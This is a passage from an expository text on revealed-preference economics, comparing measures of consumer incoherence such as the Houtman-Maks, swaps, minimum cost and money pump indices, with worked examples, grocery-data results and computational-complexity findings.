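NP-hardness concerns the worst case as the data grow, so it doesn't show that a typical data set of 50 choices is difficult. Economists have found that the measure is easy to compute for such data sets with the right method.

Choi and colleagues could not calculate the exact index for six of their 93 subjects. Dean and Martin solved all six with a two-step method that works with the cycles directly instead of searching through subsets.

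1. List the cycles in the revealed preferences, leaving out any cycle that contains a smaller one.
2. Find the smallest group of observations that includes at least one from every cycle on the list.

The second step is the *minimum set covering problem*, which is NP-hard. But researchers have studied it for decades because it also arises in scheduling trains and planning cities, and standard software solves most practical cases quickly. Computing the score for each of the six subjects took less than an eighth of a second. The exact scores were sometimes much higher than the earlier lower bounds. Choi and colleagues could establish only that at least 31 of one subject's choices were consistent, but the exact number was 43. Dean reports that on simulated data the method can handle data sets about ten times as large as those that economists' earlier methods could handle.

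Listing the cycles can be a problem because their number may grow exponentially. Heufer and Hjertstrand avoid this with an integer program, an optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The program has an unknown vₜ for each observation, equal to 1 if the observation is kept and 0 if it is dropped, and a utility number Uₜ for each bundle. It maximizes the sum of the vₜ subject to two conditions. If a kept observation reveals that xₜ is preferred to xₛ, then Uₜ must be at least Uₛ, and if the preference is strict, Uₜ must be greater. Such numbers exist exactly when the remaining observations satisfy GARP, so the solution is the exact index. On the same 93 subjects, the program took 1.42 seconds on average and never more than 3.3.

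A simpler method works when there are only two goods, because any violation of GARP then includes a contradiction between two observations, and longer cycles need not be checked. Heufer and Hjertstrand adapted an algorithm by Gross and Kaiser that deletes observations one at a time, starting with those that contradict the most others. It took at most 0.4 seconds per subject, and Demetry and Hjertstrand's later version for the statistics program Stata took at most 0.053. The algorithm can occasionally delete more observations than necessary, which makes its result only a lower bound, though Gross and Kaiser argued that this is very rare. The hardness proof does not cover the two-good case, because it uses as many goods as there are observations.

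*Computing Revealed Preference Goodness of fit Measures with Integer Programming* (Demuynck and Rehbeck, 2023) gives the most general programs. They compute the Houtman-Maks index, an average version of Varian's index and the minimum cost index described below, and they also work for budgets that aren't linear. Every calculation on the paper's experimental data sets took less than 3 seconds.

So for laboratory data, the difficulty of computing the index is no longer a good reason to avoid it. The index might still be hard to compute for much larger data sets, such as years of supermarket records, and the hardness results mean that no fast approximation is guaranteed to be usefully accurate.

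### Whether a tremble should count as much as a large reversal

A more serious objection is that the index ignores how bad each contradiction is. Dean gives an example of two shoppers who each have 10 to spend, first at prices (2, 2) and then at prices (3, 1). The first buys (1, 4) and then (3, 1). The second buys (2, 3) and then (3, 1). Both contradict themselves and score 1 out of 2. But at the second prices, the first shopper's earlier bundle would have cost 7, a saving of 3, while the second shopper's would have cost 9, a saving of only 1.

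A tiny change in a purchase can also change the score a lot. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* gives an example where an agent buys (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2), spending 12 each time. At the first prices (2, 5) would have cost 9, and at the second prices (4, 4) would have cost exactly 12, so the choices violate GARP and the index is 1 out of 2. If the agent had instead bought roughly (3.997, 4.007) the first time, that bundle would have cost 12.01 at the second prices, which is more than the agent spent. GARP would then have held, and the index would have been 2 out of 2.

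The paper proves that no index can be both continuous and accurate, meaning that it gives a perfect score only to data that satisfy GARP. The Houtman-Maks index is accurate, so it has to jump. In the example, the data satisfy GARP as the first purchase approaches (4, 4) but violate it at (4, 4) itself. A continuous index would have to give a perfect score there too, as Afriat's and Varian's indices do. Choosing an index therefore means accepting either jumps or perfect scores for some data that violate GARP, and the paper finds no principled way to decide between them.

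Whether to count mistakes without weighing their severity depends on where the mistakes come from. Suppose an agent has a fixed chance of overlooking its best option, and picks one of the others at random when it does. The severity of each mistake is then a matter of luck, and only the frequency of mistakes reflects anything about the agent, so a count is the right kind of summary. Now suppose the agent instead misjudges the value of every option by some random amount. It will often confuse options that it likes about equally and seldom confuse options that are far apart in value. A large reversal is then better evidence of poor judgement than a small one, and counting mistakes discards that evidence.

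The second account seems more plausible for most purchases, since people who divide a budget between goods are often off by a little. One could reduce the problem by ignoring small cost differences before counting. For instance, one could apply Afriat's relaxed relation at e = 0.95 and then find the largest consistent subset. The original running example would still score 1 out of 2, but the milder variant, where the other bundle would have cost 4.9 instead of 4, would score 2 out of 2. This requires a threshold, however, which is as hard to justify here as it is for Afriat's index. The objection therefore succeeds where the data contain prices, but without prices one needs some other way to judge how severe a violation is.

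### Counting the better options that the agent passed over

Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, find such an indication in the choices themselves. Their *swaps index* takes a possible ranking of the options and counts, for each choice, how many options on the menu rank above the chosen one. These are the options that would have to change places with the chosen one for the choice to be right. The index is the average number of swaps under the ranking that makes this number smallest:

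swaps index = min over rankings P of Σ f(A, a) · (number of options in A that P ranks above a),

where f(A, a) is the share of observations in which the agent chose a from menu A.

In the fruit cycle, the ranking apple, pear, fig requires one swap, for the choice of a fig over an apple. No ranking requires fewer, so the index is 1/3. This is also the share of observations that the Houtman-Maks index discards. The two indices always agree when every menu has two options, because an agent can't pass over more than one better option in each menu.

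The swaps index and the Houtman-Maks index differ on larger menus. Suppose an agent makes 99 choices that fit the ranking a, b, c, with 33 from each pair of options, and then makes one choice from all three. If it picks b, its second-best option, the swaps index is 0.01. If it picks c, the worst, the swaps index is 0.02. The Houtman-Maks index is 99 out of 100 in both cases.

The swaps index is also better at recovering what an agent really prefers. Consider 23 choices by an agent whose true ranking is a, b, c, but which makes mistakes:

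- From {b, c}, it chooses b four times and c five times.
- From {a, b, c}, it chooses a ten times, b three times and c once.

The true ranking requires discarding nine choices and the false ranking a, c, b only eight, so the Houtman-Maks method picks the wrong ranking. The swaps method picks the right one, because the true ranking needs 10 swaps and the false one needs 11. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the true ranking always minimizes swaps if, for any two options, the agent chooses the better one more often than the worse one when both are available. Both accounts of mistakes described above satisfy this condition. The condition can fail when an agent doesn't notice some options, because a good option that usually goes unnoticed will seldom be chosen.

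They also show that the swaps index follows from seven axioms. The axiom that most clearly separates it from the Houtman-Maks index is that a mistaken choice from a large menu is as bad as making the same choice separately from two smaller menus that together contain the same options and share only the chosen one. If the agent picks c when a and b are both better, the swaps index counts two faults, one against a and one against b, whereas Houtman and Maks would discard one observation.

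The number of better options measures severity only if the options are fairly evenly spaced in value. If a menu contains five nearly identical better options, choosing the sixth counts as five swaps, although the agent may have lost hardly anything. For purchases, where a budget allows infinitely many bundles, a version of the index measures the portion of the affordable bundles that the agent would have liked better. That version is continuous, so by the impossibility result it is no longer accurate.

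### Charging for each comparison

Where there are prices, one can keep the idea of discarding evidence and charge more for strong evidence than for weak. The *minimum cost index*, which Dean and Martin proposed after their work on computing the Houtman-Maks index, does this. It discards individual comparisons instead of whole observations. If the agent bought xₜ when xₛ was available, the price of discarding that comparison is the amount the agent would have saved by buying xₛ. Shiozawa (2015), in *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test*, gives the definition, which amounts to

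minimum cost index = min over D of Σ pₜ·(xₜ − xₛ) / total spending,

where D is any set of comparisons whose removal leaves no cycles, and the sum covers the comparisons from t to s in D.

The running example has two comparisons, each worth 1, and discarding either breaks the cycle. The agent spent 10 in total, so the index is 0.1. For the milder variant, it is 0.01. Dean's two shoppers, who have the same Houtman-Maks index, get 0.1 and 0.05 on this index. If the contradiction in the running example were the only one in a hundred purchases of 5 each, the index would be 0.002, so it depends on both how often contradictions occur and how large they are.

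Shiozawa proved that the minimum cost index is also NP-hard. The proof starts from the *feedback arc set problem*, in which one removes the fewest arrows from a graph, instead of the fewest nodes, so that no loops remain. It creates one good and one observation for each node. In each observation, the agent buys that node's good at a price of 2, while goods at the end of an arrow from that node cost 1 and all others cost 3. Each arrow then becomes a comparison that costs exactly 1 to discard, so the minimum cost, before dividing by total spending, equals the smallest number of arrows that must be removed. Shiozawa notes that approximation algorithms for the feedback arc set problem can also be used for the index.

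The index counts only the cost of the cheapest way to break a cycle. In another example of Dean's, an agent buys a first bundle when a second was 1 cheaper, the second when a third was 1 cheaper, and the third when the first was 10 cheaper. The minimum cost is 1, because discarding either of the comparisons with a difference of 1 breaks the cycle. This interprets the agent charitably, as having made one small mistake and having paid the extra 10 because of a real preference. An arbitrageur who traded with the agent around the whole cycle would collect 12.

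## The view that incoherence is the money an arbitrageur can take (the money pump index)

In Dean's example of three purchases with savings of 1, 1 and 10, the minimum cost index counts 1, while an arbitrageur would collect 12. In 2011, Echenique and colleagues proposed the money pump index (MPI), which counts the full 12. It scores a violation of GARP by the amount an arbitrageur could take from the agent in one trip around the cycle, as a share of what the agent spent on the purchases in that cycle.

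### The definition and the case for it

Take a cycle x₁ R x₂ R … R xₙ in which xₙ P x₁. At the prices of each observation k, the arbitrageur sells the agent xₖ, the bundle it wanted at those prices, and buys the next bundle in the cycle, which costs no more. At the last observation he buys x₁. By then he has bought and sold every bundle once, so his stock is unchanged, and his profit is the money pump cost of the cycle. Dividing by the agent's spending gives the index:

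MPI = Σₖ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σₖ pₖ·xₖ, where xₙ₊₁ means x₁.

The running example scores 2/10 = 0.2, and its milder variant scores 0.02. The agent that cycled from apple to pear to fig spent 2 each time, though another fruit cost 1, so it scores 3/6 = 0.5. Dean's two shoppers, who have the same Houtman-Maks index, score 0.25 and 0.15.

For a cycle of two purchases, the profit simplifies to (p₁ − p₂)·(x₁ − x₂), which is the change in each good's price times the change in the amount bought, summed over all goods. The profit is positive when the agent, on balance, bought more of the goods when they were more expensive. In the running example, the agent bought one more unit of each good when that good cost 1 more, so the profit is 1 + 1 = 2.

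The index is appealing partly because the profit is an amount of money, which needs no further interpretation. Echenique and colleagues also stress that the index uses every step of the cycle. Afriat's index lowers e only until the cycle breaks at its weakest step, so the size of the other steps makes no difference. The money pump adds up all the steps, so the two indices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data.

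One argument for counting every step is that the total equals the loss from a single mistake. On the charitable reading behind the minimum cost index, Dean's agent valued the third bundle at 10 more than the first. If its first purchase was also right, it valued the first bundle at 1 more than the second, and so the third at 11 more than the second. Yet it bought the second when the third was 1 cheaper. That mistake cost it 12, exactly what the arbitrageur would collect. The total is the same whichever purchase is treated as the mistake. The argument assumes that a unit of money was worth the same to the agent on all three occasions, an assumption that comes up again in the statistical test below.

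### Two years of groceries

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to supermarket scanner records of 494 households, which shopped at four stores in a large city in the American Midwest between June 1991 and June 1993. The records cover 103,345 transactions in fourteen categories, including bacon, cereal, coffee and ice cream. The researchers chose food because they did not expect spending on it to change much with income.

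They merged items of the same brand and added up each household's purchases over four-week periods, which reduces the problem of households stocking up during a sale. That left 26 observations per household. Testing GARP requires knowing what each bundle would have cost in every other period, so they kept only brands with a price in all 26 periods, which removed about an eighth of the purchases.

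About 80 per cent of the households violated GARP. The table shows the results as the researchers searched for longer cycles.

| Longest cycle searched | Possible cycles per household | Households that violate GARP | Mean number of violations | Mean MPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 purchases | 325 | 395 | 3.0 | 6.2% |
| 3 purchases | 5,525 | 396 | 4.8 | 6.1% |
| 4 purchases | 95,225 | 396 | 6.0 | 6.1% |

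The median MPI was also about 6 per cent. All but a handful of the households that violated GARP had a median violation below 10 per cent. Checking longer cycles identified only one more household that violated GARP, so in these data testing pairs of purchases is nearly as good as testing GARP in full.

Echenique and colleagues translate 6 per cent into about $12.80, using average monthly food spending of $213. A cycle contains at least two periods, so an arbitrageur who exploited a typical two-period violation would collect about twice that, which is only about half a per cent of what such a household would spend on food in two years.

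Some of the violations may come from the method of analysis rather than the households' choices. Dean and Martin (2011), in *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, warn that grouping goods into categories can create cycles that were not in the original purchases. The grocery study also has to assume that food is separable from everything else, meaning that other purchases affect what a household eats only by changing how much money is left for food. A household that does not fit this assumption could look incoherent when it is not.

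### Whether errors in the prices could explain the violations

The study may also find false violations because it uses shelf prices, and households with coupons paid less. Subtracting the coupons would not fully solve this, because the records show only coupons that were used, and GARP also depends on the prices of goods the household did not buy. About 86 per cent of transactions took place at the shelf price.

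So they built a test of whether a coherent household could have produced the money pump in the data if the recorded prices were slightly wrong. For a cycle of two purchases, the test works as follows.

1. Write each observed price vector as p = q + ε, where q is the true one and ε is a random error.
2. If the household is coherent at the true prices, Afriat's theorem supplies positive numbers λ₁ and λ₂ with λ₁ q₁·(x₁ − x₂) + λ₂ q₂·(x₂ − x₁) ≤ 0. Each λ is the worth of one more unit of money at that purchase.
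3. Assume that λ₁ = λ₂. Then (q₁ − q₂)·(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 0, which means that at the true prices the two trades would bring the arbitrageur no profit.
4. The observed profit can therefore be at most (ε₁ − ε₂)·(x₁ − x₂), the part that comes from the errors.
5. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that part has mean zero and standard deviation √2·σ·d, where d is the distance between the two bundles. A profit of more than 1.645 times this figure is evidence against coherence at the 5 per cent level.

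In the running example d = √2, so the threshold is 3.29σ. The arbitrageur's profit is 2, so the test rejects coherence if σ is below about 0.61. An error of 0.61 would be very large for prices of 1 and 2, so mismeasured prices are a poor explanation for this agent's apparent incoherence.

Echenique and colleagues took σ from the spread of coupon discounts, 1.11 cents per unit. At the 5 per cent level, no violation in the grocery data was large enough to reject rationality.

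This is weaker evidence for coherence than it sounds, because the test under-rejects by design. Step 4 treats every coherent household as if its profit at the true prices were exactly zero. For most it would be negative, and errors would have to offset that loss before any money pump appeared. The chance of wrongly rejecting a coherent household is therefore below 5 per cent, and the chance of detecting an incoherent one is also lower. The researchers tried to compensate by assuming smaller errors. They had to cut σ to a fifth of its estimated value before the test rejected about 5 per cent of the violations, which they consider "rather convincing evidence". This does show that the result holds even if σ was greatly overestimated. But failing to reject coherence shows only that coupons could account for the violations, and the households may still be incoherent.

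The test is also less closely tied to the index than the paper suggests. The milder variant of the running example has an MPI one tenth as large, yet the test again rejects if σ is below 0.61, because moving the two bundles closer together shrinks the profit and the threshold in the same proportion. For cycles of two purchases, the result depends on how far prices moved compared with the likely error, and on whether the agent's purchases moved with them. The amount of money that can be extracted from a violation therefore doesn't determine whether it is statistically significant. Echenique and colleagues describe the 6 per cent as small both in money and statistically, but these are separate findings.

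Step 3 assumes equal marginal utility of income, meaning that an extra dollar would have been worth the same to the household at each purchase. The authors think this is reasonable for groceries, but it excludes some coherent agents, such as Polisson and Quah's household that bought twice as much in a festive season when prices had doubled, for which (p₁ − p₂)·(x₁ − x₂) is 2. In effect, the assumption gives the agent a quasilinear utility function, one in which money always adds utility at the same rate. Lanier and colleagues have since made such functions central to the theory of money pumps. The assumption is fairly harmless for the grocery result, because if it is false, the test may reject coherent households, and here it rejected none.

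*Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) raises further objections. The analyst has to know or guess the size of the errors. The test also gives every price the same error, so the units matter. Recording coffee in grams instead of kilograms changes the distance between two bundles, and therefore the threshold, even though spending is the same. The paper's main objection is to taking rationality as the null hypothesis.

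Their own test takes random behaviour as the null hypothesis. It keeps the agent's budgets fixed and shuffles among them the proportions in which the agent bought the goods. If the agent chose its proportions at random, the actual arrangement should score no better than the shuffled ones. Shuffling the running example gives (2.5, 1.25) at prices (1, 2) and (1.25, 2.5) at prices (2, 1), which is coherent, so the agent's actual choices were less coherent than the shuffled ones. Two purchases are too few to test the hypothesis, but 26 can be arranged in an enormous number of ways. Cherchye and colleagues note that the money pump index could be used to score these arrangements, just as the CCEI is.

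### Which households had the larger money pumps

Echenique and colleagues also related the index to the characteristics of the 480 households for which they had data. They used a Tobit regression, a method for outcomes that are often exactly zero, on all 325 pairs of periods for each household. They report larger money pumps among older, poorer, less educated and smaller households.

The estimates support only part of this. In the regression that includes all four characteristics, poorer households have significantly larger money pumps than middle- or high-income households, and households of up to two people have significantly larger money pumps than households of more than four. The estimates for age and education are in the reported direction but are not significant at the 5 per cent level.

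The finding about household size is odd, since one would expect several people with different tastes to be less consistent than one person. Dean and Martin found something similar in separate data from 977 households in the Denver area, where households with a single head were less consistent than those with more than one. Households under 40 were somewhat more consistent than those aged 40 to 59.

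A household's tastes might also change over time, and Echenique and colleagues show that the money pump can detect this. Suppose a household switches between two utility functions while prices barely change. Its purchases then jump although its budget has hardly moved, and if prices happen to move in the same direction as the purchases, there is a violation. For a given change in prices, the bigger the jump, the more money the arbitrageur makes.

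The researchers used ice cream to check this. If people like it more in summer, cycles that combine summer and winter should have high scores. Those cycles had an average MPI of 1.52 per cent, against 2.16 per cent for cycles that combined winter and spring. The researchers conclude that tastes in the data look stable. They also mention another possible explanation: shops tend to lower the price of a food when demand for it peaks, which could hide a change in taste. A household that buys more ice cream in July because it is hot will then look just like one that buys more because it is cheap.

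### Shoppers who choose at random

The usual way to check whether budgets give households enough chances to contradict themselves is to simulate random choices, a method due to Bronars. Echenique and colleagues drew random spending shares for each household in each period and repeated the simulation 100 times. On average, only 3 or 4 of the 494 simulated households violated GARP, compared with 396 of the real ones.

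On the standard interpretation, the data could hardly have revealed incoherence. That is a strange conclusion, since four fifths of the households in the data were incoherent. The authors blame the check, because random behaviour can look very much like rational behaviour, as Gary Becker pointed out in 1962. A good check would use a clearly irrational way of choosing, but there is no agreed candidate because, they say, there is "only one way to be rational, but many more ways to be irrational".

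The reply seems right. An agent that always spends the same share of its budget on each good is perfectly coherent, because it buys less of whatever becomes more expensive. Random shares vary between periods, but when an agent spreads its money over many brands, the effects of this variation on the cost of its bundles probably tend to cancel out. Real households are likely to buy a few brands and switch between them, which gives them more opportunity to choose incoherently.

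Dean and Martin's results also suggest that random choice is not the worst an agent can do. When they pooled the purchases of 30 households and treated them as one agent, removing all the cycles meant discarding comparisons worth about 12 per cent of spending. For pools of random choosers, the figure was 8 per cent. Single households, however, did better than random choosers. Removing the cycles meant discarding comparisons worth 0.16 per cent of spending for the average household, compared with 0.45 per cent for random choosers with the same budgets.

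So 0.16 per cent was about a third of what random choice would produce, though it looks negligible. The 6 per cent in the grocery study has no such benchmark, because Echenique and colleagues report how many of the simulated households violated GARP but not how large their money pumps were.

### From many cycles to one score

The MPI belongs to a cycle, and an agent may have many. With 26 purchases, the number of possible cycles is

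Σₖ C(26, k)·(k − 1)! ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵,

where k runs from 2 to 26, C(26, k) is the number of ways to choose k purchases, and (k − 1)! is the number of different orders in which a cycle can visit them. A computer that checked a billion cycles a second would need more than a billion years for one household. This is why Echenique and colleagues stopped at cycles of four. They summarized each household by the mean or median of the violations they had found.

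In a 2013 comment, Smeulders and three co-authors proved that computing the exact mean or median money pump index is NP-hard, so a practical method for large data sets is unlikely. Anyone who could compute them quickly could also count the loops in any network, which is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

The proof for the mean starts with a network and constructs purchases whose cycles match its loops. It then adds two purchases that contradict each other but form no cycle with the rest. There are two versions of this construction, and the extra cycle has an MPI of, say, 0.1 in one and 0.2 in the other. Only that cycle changes the mean, so if the two means differ by 0.001, there must be 0.1/0.001 = 100 cycles in total, 99 of them from the network. The construction needs slightly more goods than the network has nodes, and it is an open question whether the problem remains hard when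 the number of goods is fixed.

The co-authors suggested using the largest and smallest MPI of any violation instead, since a computer can find both quickly. To see why the maximum is easier than the mean, pick a trial value r and ask whether any cycle has an MPI above r. That is the same as asking whether, for some cycle,

Σₖ [pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) − r pₖ·xₖ] > 0.

Each step now has a single number, the arbitrageur's profit minus r times the agent's spending, and the question is whether these numbers add up to more than zero around some cycle. In the running example, each step has a profit of 1 and spending of 5. At r = 0.1 both numbers are 0.5, so their sum is positive, and at r = 0.3 both are −0.5, so it is negative. Repeatedly testing values of r in between narrows the range around 0.2.

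Standard algorithms can find the maximum MPI without listing every cycle. They store only the best route found so far from one purchase to another. They don't need to track which purchases a route has already visited, because a cycle that passes through the same purchase twice splits into two smaller cycles, at least one of which has an MPI as high as the whole. These shortcuts don't work for the mean, because every cycle contributes to it. The time needed to find the maximum grows roughly with the cube of the number of purchases. Computing both measures for all 494 grocery households took a few seconds.

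Among the 396 households that violated GARP, the maximum averaged 9.4 per cent and the minimum 3.4 per cent. The two were equal for 74 households, and the highest maximum was 40 per cent. The co-authors suggest the midpoint between the maximum and minimum as an estimate of the mean. This midpoint averages 6.4 per cent, close to the 6.1 per cent that Echenique and colleagues found, although their figure covers only short cycles.

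Besides being easy to compute, the maximum has the advantage that additional purchases can never lower it. Suppose an agent has one violation with an MPI of 0.2 and then commits another, unrelated one with an MPI of 0.02. The maximum stays at 0.2, but the mean and median fall to 0.11 and the minimum falls to 0.02. By those three measures, the agent is more coherent after the second violation than before it.

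The maximum, like Afriat's index, doesn't measure how often an agent's choices are inconsistent. *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations* (Dean and Martin, 2016) presents its index as the first to account for both the number and the severity of violations. Adding up the money pump profits from all of an agent's cycles to account for both would count some purchases several times, because cycles often share purchases.

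## What an arbitrageur's greatest possible profit measures

In 2024, Lanier and colleagues avoided this double counting by introducing the total money pump, which is the most an arbitrageur could take from an agent over a whole data set if he can use each purchase only once. In *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026) prove that this greatest profit equals the least the agent can have wasted, under two definitions of waste that don't involve an arbitrageur. This is their main theorem, and it is the strongest theoretical argument for using extractable loss as a measure of incoherence.

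### The best rearrangement of the purchases

In each period t, the arbitrageur sells the agent the bundle it wants, xₜ, and buys some bundle yₜ at the same prices. He has to finish with the stock he started with, so his purchases y₁, …, y_T must be the agent's own T bundles in some order. The total money pump is his profit from the best order:

total money pump = max over rearrangements of Σₜ pₜ·(xₜ − yₜ).

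In the running example, the arbitrageur can keep the two bundles in their places and earn nothing, or swap them and earn 2. The most he can earn is therefore 2, which is 0.2 of the 10 the agent spent.

Suppose an agent commits two violations that share no purchases, one worth 2 to the arbitrageur and the other worth 0.2. The arbitrageur can exploit both, so his greatest possible profit is at least 2.2. If the violations share a purchase, he can exploit only one of them or find a rearrangement that earns more than either. His greatest possible profit therefore reflects both the number and the size of the violations without counting any purchase twice.

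Twenty-six purchases have about 4 × 10²⁶ possible orders, but the arbitrageur can find the best one without trying them all. This is an *optimal transport* problem, like matching bakeries to cafés to minimize delivery costs. Here the arbitrageur matches prices to bundles. Fast algorithms for such problems have existed for decades.

The total is zero only if no rearrangement makes a profit, a condition called cyclical monotonicity. This is stricter than GARP, because the arbitrageur may now lose money in one period if he makes more in another.

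### Two accounts of waste

One account assumes that the agent has a *quasilinear* utility function, in which each unit of money it keeps is always worth 1. Buying x at prices p gives it U(x) − p·x, where U(x) is what the goods are worth to it in money. In period t it gave up

maxₓ [U(x) − pₜ·x] − [U(xₜ) − pₜ·xₜ],

the difference between the best result available and the one it got. Adding these amounts over all periods gives the waste under U. Since nobody observes U, the measure uses whichever utility function makes the waste smallest. Allen and Rehbeck proposed this measure in *Satisficing, Aggregation, and Quasilinear Utility* (2026), with satisficing in mind, which means settling for an option that is good enough.

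The other account treats all the purchases as one plan with an additive utility, U(x₁) + … + U(x_T). It calculates the least money that would have bought the same total utility if the agent could have spent any amount in each period. The waste is what the agent spent minus this amount, and the measure again uses the U that makes the waste smallest. Lanier and colleagues show that this measure is a version of Afriat's index. When divided by total spending, it equals the inefficiency of an agent that buys everything in a single purchase and has an additive utility function.

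The theorem is that both amounts equal the total money pump. In the running example, take the utility function used for Afriat's index, U(a, b) = min {a + 2b, 2a + b}. At prices (1, 2), the highest possible value of utility minus spending is 0, which the agent could have achieved by buying (2, 1), with utility 4, for 4. It bought (1, 2), also with utility 4, for 5, and so gave up 1. It gave up another 1 in the other period, for a total of 2. On the additive account, it spent 10 to get a total utility of 8 that it could have had for 8, so it again wasted 2.

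### Why the amounts are equal

The easy half of the proof shows that the waste can't be smaller than the profit. For the quasilinear account it goes as follows.

1. Choose any utility function U and any rearrangement y₁, …, y_T.
2. In period t the agent could have bought yₜ, so its best available result was at least U(yₜ) − pₜ·yₜ.
3. It actually got U(xₜ) − pₜ·xₜ, so it gave up at least U(yₜ) − U(xₜ) + pₜ·(xₜ − yₜ).
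4. Add these amounts over all periods. The utilities cancel, because the y's are the same bundles as the x's in a different order.
5. That leaves Σₜ pₜ·(xₜ − yₜ), which is the arbitrageur's profit.

This holds for every U and every rearrangement, so the smallest possible waste is at least as large as the greatest possible profit. In the additive account, the rearranged bundles have the same total utility and cost less by exactly the arbitrageur's profit, so the agent could have saved at least that much.

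The harder half of the proof is to find a utility function under which the waste is no larger than the profit. Let y₁, …, y_T be the arbitrageur's best rearrangement, and treat him as a shopper who bought yₜ at prices pₜ. Nobody can money-pump this shopper, because if another rearrangement gave the same bundles for less, the arbitrageur would have used it in the first place. His purchases therefore satisfy cyclical monotonicity, and by an earlier theorem of Brown and Calsamiglia there is a well-behaved U for which each yₜ is the best quasilinear choice at prices pₜ. Under this U, the "at least" in steps 2 and 3 becomes "exactly", so the waste equals the profit.

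The additive result follows because, under any given U, the additive waste is at least the profit and at most the quasilinear waste. When the profit and the quasilinear waste are equal, the additive waste must equal them too.

Allen and Rehbeck had already shown that their measure is at least as large as the profit from any single cycle. They also showed that a linear program can compute it. The program looks for a number uₜ and an allowance εₜ ≥ 0 for each observation that

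minimize Σₜ εₜ, subject to uₛ ≤ uₜ + pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) + εₜ for all s and t.

These are Afriat's inequalities with every λₜ set to 1, plus an allowance for error. For the running example, they become u₂ ≤ u₁ − 1 + ε₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 1 + ε₂. Adding them gives ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ 2, so the minimum total error is 2. However, the program doesn't determine which purchase was at fault. If u₁ = u₂, each allowance is 1, but if u₂ = u₁ + 1, the first is 2 and the second is 0.

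### Arbitrageurs who cannot see the future

The 2026 paper proves that in the long run an arbitrageur doesn't need perfect foresight to achieve the total money pump, even though the best order depends on prices and purchases that haven't happened yet. He only needs to know how often each set of prices occurs and how often the agent buys each bundle.

Suppose that the two sets of prices in the running example occur at random, each on half of all days, and that the agent keeps buying as before. The arbitrageur buys (2, 1) whenever prices are (1, 2), buys (1, 2) whenever they are (2, 1), and sells the agent whatever it wants. He earns 1 a day, and over time he buys each bundle as often as he sells it. Even if he knew the future, he could not earn more on average. The general result requires that the probabilities of prices and purchases don't drift over time and that distant periods are nearly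 independent.

Under the same condition, the total divided by the number of periods converges to this long-run profit. Short records tend to understate it, because the measure uses the utility function that best fits the recorded purchases. With a single purchase, the total is always zero.

### Agents that misread prices

The minimum waste across utility functions is a lower bound, since the agent's true utility function may imply more waste. Lanier and colleagues identify a case in which the bound is exact. In this case, the agent has a quasilinear utility function and chooses perfectly, but responds to the wrong prices. If the prices it perceives occur with the same frequencies as the real ones, its true utility function is among those that minimize long-run waste. With enough data, and under some further technical conditions, linear programs can then recover both the real waste and how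 much more the agent values one bundle than another.

An agent that responds to old prices satisfies this condition. Let S be the difference in average spending between a buyer that ignores prices and one that buys the same mix of bundles as cheaply as possible. Suppose that each period's prices keep a share α of the previous period's departure from their long-run average, plus a random shock. An agent whose information is k periods out of date then wastes

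(1 − αᵏ) S

per period. If α is 0.9, information one period old costs it 10 per cent of S, and information seven periods old costs it 52 per cent. If α is 0, any delay costs it the whole of S, because old prices reveal nothing about current ones.

A similar formula applies to an agent that fails to notice the current prices with probability β and keeps using the last ones it noticed. It wastes a fraction β(1 − α)/(1 − αβ) of S. When β is one half, that is 9 per cent of S if α is 0.9 and 50 per cent if α is 0. The agent is equally inattentive in both cases, so the extractable loss depends on how prices behave as well as on the agent.

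The bound can also miss waste completely. Suppose an agent values x units of a good at 4√x but reads every price as half its actual amount. When the price is 2, it buys 4 units, which are worth 8 to it and cost 8. Buying one unit, worth 4, for 2 would have left it better off by 2. Yet it buys exactly what an agent would buy if it read prices correctly and valued the good twice as much. No arbitrageur can therefore profit by rearranging its purchases, and the total money pump is zero however many purchases it makes.

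### The festive household

Lanier and colleagues raise an objection to their own measure, using the household that bought (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and then, in a festive season, (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). In the first period, the arbitrageur sells (1, 1) to the household for 2 and buys (2, 2) for 4, a loss of 2. In the second, he sells (2, 2) to the household for 8 and buys (1, 1) for 4, a gain of 4. The total money pump is 2, even though the household's choices satisfy GARP.

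The quasilinear model can't allow for a change in the worth of money between periods. If (1, 1) was the right choice in the first period, the larger bundle was worth at most 2 more than the smaller one. If (2, 2) was the right choice in the second, it was worth at least 4 more. The arbitrageur collects the difference of 2. Afriat's theorem lets the worth of money, λₜ, vary between periods. If money was worth half as much relative to food during the festival, both purchases were right.

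The remedy is to forbid the arbitrageur from losing money in any round, so he may buy yₜ only if it costs no more than xₜ at that period's prices. His greatest profit under this rule is the *constrained total money pump*. For the festive household this profit is zero, because the swap begins with a loss.

In general, the constrained total is zero exactly when GARP holds. If the choices violate GARP, the arbitrageur can profit without a losing round by trading around the violating cycle and leaving the other bundles in place. Conversely, any rearrangement that makes a profit without a losing round must contain such a cycle.

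A matching theorem holds for the constrained total, which equals the smallest quasilinear utility the agent can have given up if the alternatives in each period include only bundles that cost no more than it spent. The total also equals the least the agent could have saved at the same additive utility without spending more in any period. The easy half of the proof needs no change, because the rule makes every yₜ one of these alternatives. The linear program is the same, except that it keeps the inequality for s and t only if xₛ cost no more than xₜ at prices pₜ. For the festive household, that leaves just u₁ ≤ u₂ − 4 + ε₂, which holds with no allowance if u₂ is 4 greater than u₁.

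### How the measures respond to small changes

The constrained total also avoids a fault of averages. Lanier and colleagues give an example with three observations in which a small change removes violations of GARP but raises the average money pump from 1.5 to 2. These figures are amounts of money, not shares of spending. Three purchases of fruit produce the same figures:

- The agent buys an apple for 2 when a pear costs 1 and a fig costs 3.
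- It buys a pear for 2 when an apple and a fig each cost 1.
- It buys a fig for 2 when a pear also costs 2 and an apple costs 3.

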